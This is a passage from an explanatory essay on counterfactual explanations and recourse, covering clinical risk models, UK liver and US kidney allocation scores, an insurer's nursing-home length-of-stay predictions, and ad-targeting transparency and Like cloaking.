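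*LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 773 people, some with schizophrenia and some without. The features measured how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. One patient would have counted as healthy if the value for one pair of regions had risen from −0.359 to 0.431 and that for another pair had fallen from 0.282 to −0.681.

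The researchers then gave such changes to a language model and asked it to explain, in the simplest terms, the steps a patient could take to move into the healthy category. But a patient cannot set a connection between two brain regions to a chosen value. Yuan and colleagues admit that their suggestions have no established link to any treatment, and describe the method as better suited to research than to the clinic. The plain wording makes the problem worse, because a patient who reads a list of steps will assume that somebody knows how to carry them out.

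### From a 95% risk of death to 38%

A counterfactual about a drug is closer to something a doctor can use. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for patients leaving hospital after a heart attack, built using a Korean registry of about 15,600 people. The clinician chooses which features the program may change, such as drugs, and limits those changes, for example by dose.

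One example is a 62-year-old man with a badly weakened heart who was discharged without a prescription for a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart. The model gave him a 95% chance of dying within a year. Adding 4.59 milligrams of the beta-blocker bisoprolol, a dose tablets don't come in, lowered the model's estimate to 38%. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with treatment guidelines, and they are right about the direction of the effect. But no trial of beta-blockers has found that they prevent close to 60% of deaths.

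Deaths in hospital may explain this. In the registry, 3% of patients died in hospital and 6% died within a year, so about half of the first year's deaths probably happened before discharge. Patients who die in hospital never get a discharge prescription, so a missing prescription may partly indicate that the patient had already died. Discharge drugs were among the model's strongest predictors, even of death in hospital.

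Kim and colleagues also adjusted the model so that its predictions matched the death rates in the data, and they tell clinicians to read the predictions as actual likelihoods. That is reasonable for the 95%, since most patients with such a record did die. But the 38% is the death rate among similar patients who went home with the drug, and this man's risk may be very different if his doctor prescribes it.

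### How prediction under intervention works

A prediction under intervention is an estimate of what would happen to a patient if a treatment or habit changed. An ordinary risk model estimates

E[Y | X, A = a]

which is the average outcome Y among people with features X who actually had treatment a. A prediction under intervention estimates

E[Y(a) | X]

which is the average outcome if everybody with features X had treatment a. In the invented blood-pressure example, the ordinary model gives 13.8% with the pill and 5.6% without it. The correct predictions under intervention are 9% with it and 12% without, because 180 of the 2,000 people would have a heart attack if everyone took the pill and 240 if nobody did.

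Nobody could calculate the 9% and 12% from those records, since they don't show who has the severe form. The pill's effect has to be estimated from other data, ideally a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the pill, so severe cases are about equally common in both groups. A doctor can then multiply the patient's untreated risk by the relative risk from the trial, here 0.75, to estimate the risk with the pill. This assumes that the pill cuts risk by the same proportion in everybody, and that the patient resembles the people in the trial.

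For many habits there is no suitable trial, so researchers have to use records. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, did this with 453,451 New Zealanders whose doctors had assessed their risk of heart disease and stroke. To estimate the effect of giving up smoking, they used a method called inverse probability weighting:

1. Find the smokers who had quit by a later visit, within two years, and those who hadn't.
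2. Estimate from features such as age, deprivation and blood pressure how likely each person was to quit.
3. Give more weight to people who did something unlikely. If only one in five similar smokers quits, each one who does counts five times.
4. Compare the two weighted groups, which now resemble each other on every feature in the calculation.

The method works only if no unrecorded feature affects both the decision to quit and the person's health. In the pill example, severity breaks this condition. Every type of person must also include some who quit and some who carried on, and "quitting" must mean much the same thing for all of them. Only 110,250 people had a second visit in time, so Lin and colleagues also had to adjust for who came back.

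A model used at repeated check-ups can also count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 140. A pill that works only by lowering the reading to 130 cuts her risk by a fifth, to 8%. At her next visit, her record shows both the pill and the lower reading. If the model takes off a fifth for each, it will estimate her risk at 6.4% instead of 8%. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use the reading from before treatment, here 140.

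They also wanted a model that could handle any treatment, including diets and exercise plans for which doctors keep no records, so they describe each treatment by its effect on risk factors such as blood pressure and weight. This requires a diagram of what causes what, and the assumption that two treatments with the same effect on a risk factor also have the same effect on the disease through that factor. A 10-point fall in blood pressure would then affect the disease equally whether it came from a pill or from running.

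These models were tested on the records of 4 million people in the UK. Fixing the weights at their causal values made the predictions slightly less accurate, with an average gap of about 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Using an ordinary model for the first visit and the causal one only for later changes reduced the gap to about 0.1 points. The combined model therefore predicts well for people as doctors actually treated them, but whether a patient who makes a change gets the predicted benefit still depends on the causal assumptions.

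### What is a lower cholesterol level worth?

Lin and colleagues believe that clinicians often just change one of the patient's values in an ordinary risk model and read off the new risk. A counterfactual search automates this.

Rosa is an invented patient whose ratio of total cholesterol to HDL ("good") cholesterol is at least 5. Her chance of being hospitalized for, or dying of, heart disease or a stroke within five years is 3.1%, the median for people with high cholesterol in the New Zealand study. Her doctor changes the ratio in the model to 3.5 and gets 2.2%, the study's median after the same change.

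To compare this with trials, the doctor can use the 25% reduction in risk from statins, the most common cholesterol drugs, reported in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*. Rosa's risk would then be 3.1% × 0.75, or about 2.3%.

| Source of the estimate | Rosa's five-year risk | People who benefit, per 1,000 like her |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.1% | – |
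| Ordinary risk model with the ratio changed to 3.5 | 2.2% | 9 |
| Statin trials | 2.3% | 8 |
| Least favourable causal estimate by Lin and colleagues | 2.8% | 3 |

The risk model and the trials give nearly the same figure, but the trials measured what happens when people take a statin, while the model compares people who have a high ratio today with people who have a low one. These groups may have eaten and exercised differently for decades. If Rosa is considering a statin, the trial figure applies. Neither figure estimates the benefit of changing her diet, which might be as small as 3 in 1,000.

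The trial calculation also has a weakness, because it requires Rosa's risk without treatment. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes the problem of patients starting treatment during follow-up. In the New Zealand data, 17% of people were already taking cholesterol drugs at the start. Her untreated risk is therefore probably somewhat higher than 3.1%.

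The near agreement doesn't extend to other risk factors. For smokers with a median risk of 3.9%, changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" in the model gave 2.5%, while a causal estimate gave 2.8%. For people with high blood pressure, whose risk started at 4.9%, the causal estimates ranged from 3.2% to 4.5%, so treatment could benefit anywhere from 4 to 17 people in 1,000, depending on the causal method. Lin and colleagues advise researchers to state their assumptions and try several methods. If a doctor gives Rosa one exact figure, it hides this uncertainty from her.

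### What clinicians thought

Lenatti and colleagues asked seven Canadian clinicians to judge some of their diabetes suggestions. Only two worked in primary care and one in endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes. The others included a surgeon and a dermatologist.

All seven clinicians agreed with the targets for a 63-year-old woman, which included lower blood sugar and blood pressure. But the targets would also lower her HDL cholesterol from 1.1 to 0.8, and the guidelines cited in the study recommend more than 1.3 for women. Either the clinicians missed this or they thought the other changes mattered more. They also weren't especially good at judging risk. Four of them rated an 84-year-old woman's risk as minor based on her readings, and she went on to develop diabetes.

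They were divided over the suggestion that a 55-year-old man reduce his BMI from 44 to 40. Three moderately disagreed with it, two moderately agreed and two strongly agreed. Those who disagreed thought the weight loss was too small to matter, since he would still be severely obese.

Their objection applies to nearest counterfactuals in general. When Ana's score reaches 10, she gets the whole loan, so the smallest sufficient change is the best one for her. In medicine, the threshold usually marks where doctors start to offer treatment. British guidelines say doctors should consider statins for people with a ten-year risk above 10%. A patient who lowers her risk from 10.4% to 9.9% has crossed that line, but only 5 in 1,000 patients would benefit from a reduction of that size. Further reductions would help her just as much per point.

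No published study appears to have given patients clinical counterfactuals and then checked whether they understood them, acted on them or became healthier. Kim and colleagues also say they have not thoroughly studied how their program affects clinicians.

### Using counterfactuals in a consultation

Counterfactuals can still help a doctor and patient discuss the options, as long as the doctor sets limits before the search begins. The HDL example shows why checking the results afterwards isn't enough. Rosa's doctor might allow changes only to smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, only in directions that guidelines support, and only by amounts that patients have achieved.

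Some limits depend on the patient. The clinicians in the diabetes survey pointed out that people who can't move easily may be unable to exercise enough to reach a target, and that metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, is unsuitable for patients with liver or kidney disease. They also said that for a patient with very high LDL ("bad") cholesterol, preventing a heart attack may matter more than preventing diabetes. Lenatti and colleagues let the clinician decide whether to use a suggestion and the patient decide whether to follow it.

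The program could then find several combinations that meet the chosen goal, and the doctor could replace each risk from the ordinary model with a prediction under intervention. Rosa would see, for example, that a statin would probably help about 8 in 1,000 people like her, and that the benefit of a new diet is less certain. She might still choose the diet to avoid taking a pill every day.

Counterfactuals that make no sense as advice are useful to the people who check the model. If a hospital finds the explanation "if you had asthma, we would have sent you home," it learns that the model's predictions depend on the care patients already receive, and that it shouldn't use those predictions to decide who can do without that care.

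## What can a patient do when a score rations or refuses care?

A patient waiting for a liver wants better health, as Rosa does, but also wants a particular decision, as Ana does. A score ranks everyone on the list, and a patient who loses an organ to someone else wants to know what would have changed the result. Insurers make similar decisions when they use a prediction to judge how long to pay for a patient's nursing home care.

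Telling patients what to change is usually useless when a score rations or refuses care, because the score relies mostly on age, diagnoses and laboratory values, which patients can't set. The advice can also be perverse, because a sicker patient may rank higher. For example, "You would have been offered this liver if your blood results had been worse" may be a valid counterfactual explanation.

An organ list also has no fixed threshold. Ana needs 10 points no matter who else applies, while a liver patient has to outrank everyone else on the list that day. If one patient moves up, another moves down, so no advice could help every patient at once.

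### Who gets the next liver?

In March 2023 *The Lancet* published *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter by Attia, Rowe and colleagues about the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the score in 2018. Before that, livers went to regional centres, which gave priority to patients with the most severe disease.

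When a liver becomes available in the UK, a program uses 28 features of the donor and the patient to estimate how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*).

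The program counts only the first five years of survival. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. A transplant would add 37 years to the younger patient's life and 11 to the older one's, but the program counts these gains as 2 years and 4 years, so the older patient gets the liver.

The same pattern appears when the program scores patients assessed in Edinburgh, with artificial data filling in what their records lack. These are the median figures:

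| | Aged 60 or older | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease on the older UK scale | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with one, within five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill on the older scale, but the younger patients' median score was about half as high. Some of the younger patients may survive longer than the older ones without a transplant. But the five-year cap excludes most of what they stand to gain after one. A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers chose five years because they had data for that long.

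The implausible output was the program's prediction that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. In reality, patients with liver cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it. The program used separate equations for the two groups, each based on a different set of patients, which may be why the error went unnoticed. During the scheme's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score.

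Defenders of the score replied in *The Lancet* that young cancer patients often have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not predicting that cancer lengthens life.

Counterfactual explanations could have exposed both problems. Doctors would have questioned "You would have been offered this liver if you did not have cancer." Narayanan and colleagues point out that the cancer error isn't obvious from the weights in the equations and that finding it requires simulating patients, which is close to generating counterfactuals. But a recourse program like those designed for lenders would hold age and diagnosis fixed and report only that worse blood results would have been enough to get the offer. Even a counterfactual about age wouldn't include the five-year cap, because the cap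 isn't a feature of the patient.

Patients got no such explanation. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times*'s account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, no doctor could override it, and she couldn't appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She finally saw how younger patients fared under it by using an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, and his team. Anyone with such a calculator can get a counterfactual by changing only the age.

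In October 2022 NHS Blood and Transplant revised the equations, aiming to correct the cancer problem. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The review gives the share of patients who died on the list or became too ill for a transplant within a year. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since. Narayanan and colleagues nevertheless accept follow-up studies that found the scheme saves more lives than the old system, so the dispute is mainly about whose lives it saves.

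The age problem remained after both revisions. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for a review of how the score weighs age and an update on whether the cancer correction had worked. They included the account of a patient who had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list, before receiving a transplant at 27.

An official review then recommended larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 reply to the draft, backs the draft's proposals to base the score on need, with measures of quality of life, and to stop using age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support considers it essential for appeals that patients can see their scores, since they can hardly contest them otherwise.

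The review was complete by December 2025. Ian Rowe, another co-author of the *Lancet* letter, is one of the two people leading the changes (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use, so the old rule apparently still applies to patients on the waiting list.

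A need-based score would also leave some patients worse off. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant, so putting them first could mean fewer years of life from each liver.

Waiting longer would solve Ana's problem, but it doesn't raise most patients' scores because the program ignores time on the list. A patient with a low score can ask her doctors about livers that the score doesn't allocate. About half of donated livers come from people who died after their hearts stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets those. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline for some of the patients it represents. A living donor may also be able to give part of a liver.

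### A race term in a kidney formula

American kidney patients had a similar problem, with a clearer outcome. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which a formula calculates from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Healthy kidneys have a high eGFR. Patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time is a major factor in who gets a kidney.

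Many hospitals used formulas that also included race. According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses American transplant data, these formulas gave a Black patient a higher eGFR than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex, which made her kidneys look healthier.

Denise is an invented Black patient whose eGFR, calculated without the race term, falls by 2 points a year. A widely used 2009 formula multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. When her result should have been 20, the laboratory would have reported 23. By the time it reported 20, her result without the term would have been about 17, and she would have lost about 16 months of waiting time.

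A program that suggests the nearest change would have suggested lowering Denise's eGFR from 23 to 20, which would mean losing more kidney function. The counterfactual that mattered was "You would have qualified if you were not Black", and a program that treats race as immutable would never produce it.

A counterfactual can show that a decision depends on race, but people still have to decide that it shouldn't. Laboratories in effect printed such a counterfactual for years. In *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, a nephrologist told HCPLive that before 2021 reports typically showed two results, one for people who identified as Black and one for everybody else, so anyone could see that race changed the number. Doctors accepted the difference because studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people, so many thought the adjustment made the estimate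 more accurate.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, banned formulas that include race from July 2022. The ban did not correct the late start dates of people already on the list, so OPTN required hospitals to correct them under a policy described in its *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. From January 2023, hospitals had to find Black patients on their lists whose eGFR had been above 20 with the race term but 20 or lower without it, move their start dates earlier, and notify patients. Hospitals had to confirm by 3 January 2024 that they had done this.

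HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* summarises a study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 of them had their waiting time corrected, by a median of 1.7 years. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Most Black candidates received no correction but are included in that average, so the benefit to those who did was probably much larger. The policy created no extra kidneys, so some of the gain presumably came from other patients waiting longer.

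Denise would only have had to be on the list, but her hospital would have needed documents showing both results, under OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR Waiting Time Modifications*. If it couldn't find her old test results, she might have helped by asking an earlier doctor for them. The correction came too late for people who had died waiting, and it couldn't help those whose doctors had never put them on a list.

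### How many days in a nursing home?

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for a patient to recover in a nursing home. nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long such a patient will need care.

In November 2023, the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the program to refuse care that doctors had recommended. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) quotes the company's answer that the program only helps families and care providers to plan, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

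An invented example shows the danger the families describe. Five patients have the same age, diagnosis and mobility score, so they get the same prediction, but they turn out to need 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 days of care. The average, 17 days, is a sensible prediction for a nursing home planning its beds. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, it cuts off the two patients who need the most care.

The fault here would be treating an average as a limit, and a counterfactual wouldn't have revealed it. It could correctly show that the program would have predicted 25 days if the patient had been older or less mobile. But the information that separates her from the other four patients is in her therapist's notes, which the program in this example doesn't use.

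The families offer evidence from appeals instead. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports their allegation that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal, along with more than 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance. The first figure covers only denials that were appealed, though posts on social media have called it a "90% error rate" for the AI. If 20 of 10,000 refused patients appeal and 18 win, the insurer was wrong at least 18 times, but nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Appeals also test the insurer's final decisions, whatever part the program played in them. Even so, a reversal rate that high would be a good reason for any refused patient to appeal.

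The lawsuit has mainly produced disclosure so far. In February 2025 a judge let the claims based on the insurance contracts go ahead and dismissed others. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of seven disputed categories, at least in part (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the families' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). At the end of September the case was still open, and no court had decided whether the company used the program as the families allege (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

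The federal rules are stricter than they were when the refusals happened. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another qualified professional must review any refusal for lack of medical necessity. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. In April 2025 the agency chose not to finalise a separate proposal on AI and equal treatment in these plans.

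Several states have gone further for other kinds of insurance. California's law, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and any algorithm used in the decision must not rely solely on group data. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so these laws wouldn't have protected the people in the Minnesota case. Human review also achieves little if the reviewer only checks whether the patient has passed the predicted date.

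A nursing-home patient can get a decision much faster from an appeal than from a court. The plan must give her at least two days' notice before it stops paying, and she normally has until noon on the day before coverage ends to ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision. The notice gives the end date and explains how to appeal, but the plan doesn't have to send its detailed reasons until she appeals. She should therefore appeal without waiting for them, and ask her doctor or therapist to describe what she still can't do safely, such as climbing the stairs to her bedroom.

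## What use are counterfactuals to people whom marketing targets or leaves out?

Companies also use scores to decide who sees an advertisement, gets a discount or receives a letter offering a loan. Many of the people they choose would rather be left alone, and for that the company only has to stop using some of its data. Other people, like Ana, were not chosen and want what somebody else received.

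### How a targeting model chooses people

A lender may know twenty things about an applicant, while a social media platform holds thousands of small pieces of data about each user, such as the pages she has visited or liked, and hardly any of them reveals much alone. In a simple targeting model, every page is a feature with the value 1 if the user liked it and 0 if she didn't. The model learns a weight for each page, and a user's score is the sum of the weights of the pages she liked. The company then advertises to the people with the highest scores, perhaps the top 1%.

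Fernández-Loría and colleagues built such a model from the Likes of 587,745 Americans, for an imaginary firm that wanted to advertise to people over 50. The model used Likes for 10,822 Facebook pages to estimate each user's chance of being over 50, and the firm targeted anyone whose chance exceeded 41.1%. One targeted user was 34, had liked 64 pages and was given a 42% chance. One counterfactual explanation was that this user would not have seen the advertisement without the Like for Paul McCartney. Removing any one of the Likes for Elvis Presley, Neil Young or Leonard Cohen would also have been enough.

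The method comes from Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, where the traces were words. One of their programs flagged web pages with objectionable content so that advertisers could avoid them. The explanation for a flagged page was a set of words whose removal would have kept the program from flagging it, and removing only part of the set would not have been enough. The same method can explain why a company targeted a person, with Likes in place of words.

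Counterfactuals work better here than in lending. The search only removes traces such as Likes, so it rarely produces an implausible profile, since a user with 63 Likes instead of 64 is ordinary. The suggested change is also possible if the platform agrees to ignore the Like. The main difficulty is that the shortest explanation may consist of obscure pages that mean nothing to the reader. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore made the search favor popular pages. For one user, the explanation then listed pages for Star Trek and a breast cancer campaign instead of pages about the spelling of "their" and "there" and about six degrees of separation.

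### Why a list of important pages can mislead

A company could instead list the pages that contributed most to the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried this for the 34-year-old with SHAP, the program that divides a score among the features. With many features, SHAP has to estimate the contributions from random samples, and five runs gave five different top-three lists, with only the Paul McCartney page on all of them. The lists became stable when the researchers took eight times as many samples, but each run then took 21 seconds on a laptop, compared with a tenth of a second for the counterfactuals.

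The other fault is that a feature can add a lot to a score without affecting the decision, and more computing doesn't fix this. Suppose a baby shop gives a visitor 1 point for looking at prams and 1 for looking at cots, and adds 10 more for each if she also gets its newsletter. It advertises to anyone with at least 1 point. A visitor who has done all three scores 22, and SHAP credits 10 points to the newsletter and 6 each to the prams and cots. She would conclude that she should cancel the newsletter, but she would then have 2 points and still see the advertisement. She would stop seeing it only if the shop ignored both the prams and the cots.

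The fault also appeared in real data from an American veterans' organisation that asks for donations by post. The researchers' system estimated each household's chance of giving and the likely amount, multiplied the two, and selected the 5% of households with the highest results to receive a letter. For one household, SHAP gave the average size of past gifts a negative weight in the model of the amount, as if it counted against a large donation. Yet all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write to that household included the average size of past gifts. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, so its positive and negative effects can cancel out.

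### How many Likes does a person have to hide?

*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* measured how much effort it takes to "cloak", or hide Likes from a model. It used data on 164,883 Americans and models of 23 traits, and assumed that a company targets people with the top 10% of scores for each trait. For each targeted person, the researchers removed the Like with the largest weight, then the next largest, until the person fell out of the top 10%.

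The average was 7.5 Likes, out of more than 200 for a typical user. It took more when the inference was true.

| Inference | Likes to hide if it is true | Likes to hide if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 27.8 | 2.9 |
| Gay man | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| Single | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Average of all 23 traits | 9.9 | 5.6 |

So cloaking is hardest for people with a secret to protect. A company can also make it harder for everyone by choosing a different model. With naive Bayes, which treats each Like as separate evidence and so overcounts related Likes, the average number a person had to hide rose to about 50. Preventing the inference that someone is a woman meant hiding 321.

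*The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* simulated continued Facebook use rather than observing it. It set aside a random half of each person's Likes, cloaked the inference, and then gradually restored the Likes it had set aside. The model placed one user, whom the researchers call John, among likely Republicans based on 88 Likes. Hiding "Conservative" and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A took him below the threshold. By the time he had 175 Likes, including Sarah Palin and the Tea Party Patriots, he was above it again.

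John's case was typical. Among people whom the model had targeted as men, 57.6% were still hidden after they added 10% new Likes, and only 21.5% after their Likes had doubled. Hiding a few extra Likes as a safety margin, as in robust recourse, helped at first, but the benefit soon faded. Hiding whole groups of related pages, including any that the person liked later, kept 86.6% of these people hidden after their Likes doubled. The platform then has less data for recommendations that people want, though in the study its predictions of personality became only slightly worse.

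The data had no dates, so we don't know how long a doubling takes. However long it takes, a user who hides only the Likes in a counterfactual explanation will repeatedly need a new one.

### A legal off switch

Someone who wants no targeted marketing doesn't need an explanation. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object at any time to a company's use of their personal data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. They don't have to give a reason, and the company can't argue that its interests matter more. In March 2025 Meta settled a British case by agreeing not to use the personal data of the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll for targeted advertising. Because it was a settlement, it didn't oblige Meta to do the same for everybody else. People have to object to each company separately, and they will still see untargeted advertisements.

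*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes two of the targeting bans in the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, such as religion or sexual orientation, and may not show profiling-based advertisements to users they are reasonably certain are under 18. A counterfactual explanation could help prove a breach, for example by showing that a person would not have seen an advertisement without the inference that he is gay.

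For advertising that remains legal, Article 26 of the same act requires platforms to tell users the main parameters that determined who sees each advertisement and, where applicable, how to change them. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that advertising networks, which place advertisements on other companies' sites, count as platforms too. None of the credit laws requires a lender to tell Ana how to change anything. But Article 26 doesn't require platforms to identify the smallest change that would be enough, or to assure users that the advertisement will go away once they make it.

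### Can people trust "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Facebook introduced a notice with this title in 2014, and other platforms followed. In 2018 Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested Facebook's version by buying advertisements, so they knew the true targeting. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer whose browser recorded the notice. The notice gave at most one of the interests or other attributes the researchers had chosen, apparently the most common. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a harmless, common one. Some notices also mentioned attributes the researchers had never selected.

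By 2024 advertisers on Facebook could let Meta's AI choose the audience, so there might be no criteria to report. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 people. Of the advertisements for local services, which plainly depended on where the user lived, 67% had only a generic explanation, such as that the user was over 18 and in the United States.

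They also tested the "See less" button, which matters to people who want to stop seeing advertisements on one painful subject, such as women distressed by those about pregnancy. They asked a random half of the participants to press it for parenting or for weight control.

| Share of advertisements on the topic | Before | One week after |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, pressed "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
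| Parenting, did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, pressed "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova found no statistically significant difference on either topic, but they go a little too far in calling the button ineffective. People who pressed it did better than the others on both topics, and with at most 22 advertisements per person the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Users would expect the button to stop the advertisements, though, and it didn't. The researchers had also asked many participants to visit websites on their topic, which may have attracted more advertisements.

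The latest test, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), examined notices from September 2024 to March 2025 in Germany, where the Digital Services Act applies. It counted an explanation as precise if it gave actual values, such as "aged 18–24", and not just "your age". Almost all explanations on Facebook and Instagram were precise, as were 77% on X, but 99% on YouTube were vague.

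YouTube's notices also omitted information. The researchers ran 60 searches from four new profiles and found 11 advertisements that all four had received. The profile with personalisation and search history switched on got a notice listing its search terms as a reason. The other three had made the same searches, but their notices listed only the time of day and general location. People who had restricted YouTube's use of their data therefore learned less about how it was still using that data.

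Even Instagram's notices, the best of the four, do not give counterfactuals. About two-thirds of their explanations concern demographics, time or place. An explanation such as "The advertiser wants to reach women aged 25 to 40 in Germany" is precise, but it applies to millions of women and gives none of them a way to avoid the advertisement.

### People who never see the offer

A notice attached to an advertisement does not help people who never receive it. This matters most for jobs, homes and loans. Facebook settled claims of discrimination in job advertising in 2019 and in housing advertising in 2022, and removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable record of their advertisements, including the main criteria used to exclude groups of people, but these records are incomplete. Benzaamia and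 colleagues found that Meta's record gave only demographics and location, and that 46.5% of the targeting attributes Google showed to users were missing from its public record.

American lenders often choose people for loan offers by prescreening. The lender gives a credit bureau its criteria, and the bureau returns a list of people who meet them. Suppose Ana's lender asks for people who use less than 50% of their card limits. Ana uses 80%, so she gets no letter. The counterfactual is that she would have received one if she had used less than 50%, but this is poor advice, because she could apply and get the loan at 60%. She is better off asking the lender about its loans than trying to get onto its mailing list. Applying also entitles her to the lender's principal reasons if it turns her down, whereas it owes her no reasons for leaving her off a list, because it hasn't refused an application.

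People who do get a letter have stronger protection. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a prescreened letter must contain a firm offer, which the lender has to honour if the person still meets the criteria that put her on the list and any other conditions the lender set in advance, such as a minimum income. The firm offer is close to the binding promise that Wachter and colleagues wanted lenders to attach to counterfactuals. People can opt out of these letters through the credit bureaus, for five years by phone or online, or permanently by signing a form. Opting out also stops offers they might have liked, and it doesn't stop marketing based on other lists.

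It is harder to say what customers are owed when prices are personalised. Suppose a shop sends a 20% voucher for a €100 coat to people it thinks won't pay the full price. A customer who has looked at the coat four times gets no voucher, and the counterfactual is that she would have got one if she had looked once. Unlike Ana, she can act on this in seconds by opening a private browser window. If 1,000 customers who would have paid in full did the same, the shop would lose €20,000, so it has good reason not to give the explanation. EU consumer law requires online sellers to disclose that they have personalised a price by automated means, but not how they did it.

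A personalised interest rate or insurance premium is much more like a credit decision, because a high enough price works as a refusal. The Colorado General Assembly's act excludes advertising and marketing but covers personalised prices that are likely to limit someone's access to a loan, insurance or a home. A customer who missed the voucher for the coat would get nothing under the act, but a borrower whose automated quote was far above what similar borrowers got could be entitled to a notice, correction of her data and a human review.

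## What are people owed beyond what the law requires?

The law doesn't require a lender to suggest a change that Ana can make, or to tell Ben, the pensioner, that nothing he could do would make him qualify. Philosophers disagree about whether the lender owes them more, and about whether a counterfactual explanation would be the right thing to give them.

### Recourse and the ability to plan

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse is one of the things people need for a good life. Their argument runs roughly like this:

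1. People make long plans in which each step makes the next one possible. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family.
2. It makes sense to plan like this only if a person can expect to put things right when a step fails.
3. Computers and bureaucracies make many of the decisions on which such plans depend, and some of those decisions go against people.
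4. People therefore need a dependable way to get unfavourable decisions reversed.

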